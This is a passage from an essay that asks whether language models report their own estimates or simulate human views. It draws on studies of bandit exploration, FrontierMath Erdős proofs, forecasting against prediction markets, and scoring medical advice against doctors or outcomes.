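The paper's researchers also checked whether allowing two hidden numbers instead of one improved the predictions, which might have revealed a model that reports a human's view in some answers and its own in others. The predictions didn't improve. However, each domain had only about 100 test cases. If the human view and the model's own view differed in two cases out of 100, as in the medical example, a second number could hardly have improved the predictions.

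The estimate can also change while the model reasons. The researchers had two of the models reason about the same case several separate times, then sampled several probabilities after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which reasoning the model had just written. A model may therefore have no settled estimate to report on a hard question until it has reasoned about it.

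### Knowing the rule and breaking it

A model can also work out the best action correctly and then do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this with buttons that give random rewards, some higher on average than others. The player has 50 presses and wants the largest total. Always pressing the best button so far risks missing a better one, so a standard rule called UCB tries every button first, then chooses by each button's average reward plus a bonus that shrinks the more often that button is pressed.

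The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open model, to write out this rule, calculate the value of each button, and act on the result. It calculated correctly which button was best 87 percent of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the figure is 64 percent in the paper's introduction).

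Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for its payouts improved the play of the versions with two and nine billion parameters. After training, the smaller one tried more of the buttons and was less likely to repeat the most frequent button in its history. When the history contained few repetitions, it chose that button 35 percent of the time, down from 70 percent before training. According to the abstract, training also narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. But the main text reports a direct measurement of that gap only for the 27-billion-parameter model, and the training results are for the two smaller ones, so we can't tell how much of the gap training would close.

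The idea that the model is simulating a human doesn't explain this gap well, just as it didn't for the model that reported a wall and then chose that direction anyway. People may also tend to stick with a button that has given good rewards, but the study had no human players for comparison. The smallest model's repetition looks more like the general copying from the prompt seen in the experiments with wrong labels.

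Two other results point to a narrow weakness in exploration. When the researchers made the 27-billion-parameter model try every button at the start, it performed almost as well as UCB. When they trained the two-billion-parameter model on games played by UCB, it performed about as well as UCB. Imitation didn't prevent good decisions here, because the model was imitating a good player.

### Proofs that nobody had written

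If a model correctly answers a question that no person has answered, it can't have copied the answer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test built on this idea. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were unsolved in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and important. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had no internet access but could search a collection of mathematics papers from 2022 and earlier.

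In the official run, each of five models had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four solved none. Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and other people have solved some of the problems since. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's own page, keeps the counts separate:

| Who tried | Conditions | Solved, out of 68 |
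|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | One attempt each, $300 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5 | One attempt each, $300 | 0 for each model |
| GPT-6 Astra, all of Epoch AI's attempts | Repeated attempts, larger budgets | 5 |
| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | No fixed conditions | 17 |

The last count includes solutions from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. It is weak evidence of how often a model succeeds, because outsiders don't know how many attempts failed.

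These results rule out the simplest version of the worry, that a model can only repeat what people have already said, but they don't establish how much of the mathematics was original. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that new solutions often combine existing ideas, and that a small, overlooked change to a known method may solve even a famous problem.

A model could also find a new proof by simulating a mathematician. Suppose a simulated mathematician produces a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. After 3,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 percent. The checker finds it among thousands of failures. Each step could be something a mathematician might have written, yet the result is one that no mathematician had reached. (Astra needed far less luck on some of the problems. It solved one of them in all six attempts.)

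Search lets a model go beyond what people have found, provided there is a way to recognise success. Checkable rewards also help during training, because they favour methods that work over methods that merely look convincing. But there is no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for deciding whether treatment A or B is better for one patient. If a model wrote 3,000 recommendations, no program could pick out the correct one, and a majority vote would probably return the common medical opinion.

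The proofs also don't show what Astra would answer if someone asked it directly whether a conjecture was true. It might give the view that most mathematicians hold. An experimenter could test this by asking a model about conjectures that experts expected to be true but that turned out to be false, using a model trained before anyone knew the result.

### Forecasts and the crowd's price

Forecasts can be checked against what later happens, so they don't need a proof checker. Prediction markets also record what people thought beforehand. If a contract costs 70 cents and pays one dollar if an event happens, the market's probability for that event is roughly 70 percent. A researcher can compare a model's forecast with both the market's probability and the outcome.

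The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Comparing a model with a market is fair only if both have the same information. Market prices reflect news until the question closes, but a model without search tools has no information from after its training cutoff. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore compares each model with both the last market price before its cutoff and the closing price.

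Some forecasting tests show the model the market price. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes some of its questions from prediction markets and generates the rest from databases, according to Epoch AI. For the market questions, the prompt can include the market price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes the test's managers as saying that several models, including GPT-4.5, simply copy that price.

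Some language models would have scored better if they had copied the market price in their prompts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), written by the developers of the system it introduces, reports Brier scores, where lower is better, for one set of market questions. The price alone scored 0.096, while the best language model in an earlier study scored 0.109 even though its prompt contained the price. The new system scored 0.075, which suggests that it added information of its own.

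A later analysis is less favourable. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, examined the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of 11 August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the market price they had received, and none reliably did better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, 527 tests at a 5 percent threshold would show about 26 forecasters beating the price by luck alone. The two analyses cover different sets of questions, so AIA Forecaster's result could still be real.

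A model that copies the market price isn't necessarily a human simulator, even though the price is a human answer. The price combines the knowledge of many traders, so a direct reporter with nothing to add should also adopt it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calls the crowd's estimate the most powerful single input for market questions. The system it describes can run with or without that estimate, which allows a better test.

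Let m be the market price and q the model's forecast when it can't see the price. Over many resolved questions, the researcher fits

logit P(event) = c × logit(m) + d × logit(q)

If d is clearly above zero, q contains information that the price lacks. A model that returns m whenever it sees the price then discards part of its own estimate, as a human simulator would. If d is about zero, copying the price loses no accuracy, and the test can't distinguish the two rules.

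The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also finished second and fifth in the forecasting contest, which had hundreds of entrants, and people finished third and fourth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI systems took the top two places.

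That result rules out the idea that these systems can only match an ordinary forecaster, but a simulation of an excellent forecaster with much more time might also win. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the companies, attributes the advantage mainly to the amount of research, since a system can do in half an hour what would take the author a week. It also compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches because they weren't strict head-to-head contests.

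The strongest systems also do much more than ask a single model a single question. The Hindustan Times describes systems that combine models from several companies, divide the research among them and have them debate the answer. A simpler bot, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a news search, finished 33rd among the 54 most active forecasters in the spring 2026 Cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

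The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a broader claim in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human figures date from July 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Parity also doesn't show which rule a model follows, because a model and a superforecaster could score equally while erring on entirely different questions.

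A request for advice differs from most of these questions because it is about what would happen under each of several actions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that models did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts consulted for the article thought models were still behind the top superforecasters on such questions.

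An accurate conditional forecast can still lead to bad advice. Suppose doctors mostly give treatment B to their sickest patients. Patients who receive B may then recover less often than those who receive A, even if B would help every patient more. A model could accurately predict recovery based on which treatment a doctor chose and still wrongly recommend A.

### Scoring against experts or outcomes

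For medical advice, researchers can score a model against doctors' opinions or against what happened to the patients. Doctors' opinions are quicker to collect, but they can put the two rules in the wrong order. In the medical example, most doctors choose A for all 100 records, while B is better for two of them:

| Score over 100 records | Human simulator | Direct reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with most doctors | 100 | 98 |
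| Better treatment chosen | 98 | 100 |
| Expected recoveries among the two unusual patients | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The direct reporter loses two points for the two recommendations that make it more useful. A larger or more distinguished panel helps only if its members notice the pattern in the blood values.

Yamin and colleagues used tasks with both kinds of standard. The truth comes from patients' data on the heart disease and diabetes tasks, and from a specialist's probability network on the fever and crying tasks. On the latter, a perfect simulation of the specialist would look perfectly informed even if the specialist were wrong about real children. The researchers set out to test consistency, not to compare the two standards. A diagnosis recorded in the patients' data can also depend on a doctor's judgement, so recovery within ninety days would be a firmer outcome to use.

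Collecting evidence from outcomes is slow and expensive. Suppose a hospital randomly assigned treatment A or B to patients for whom the model and the doctors disagreed. It would need about 55 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between recovery rates of 50 and 75 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the model and the doctors disagree on 2 percent of records, the hospital would have to go through about 5,500 records to find those 110 patients.

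Old records could replace the trial if enough of these patients had already received each treatment. In the example, 15 of 100 doctors choose B out of habit, so some patients with the pattern would have received it. Because the groups would be unequal, the hospital would need about 9,700 records to have the same chance of detecting the difference as the trial. The comparison would also work only if the doctors who favour B see patients who are no more or less ill than other doctors' patients.
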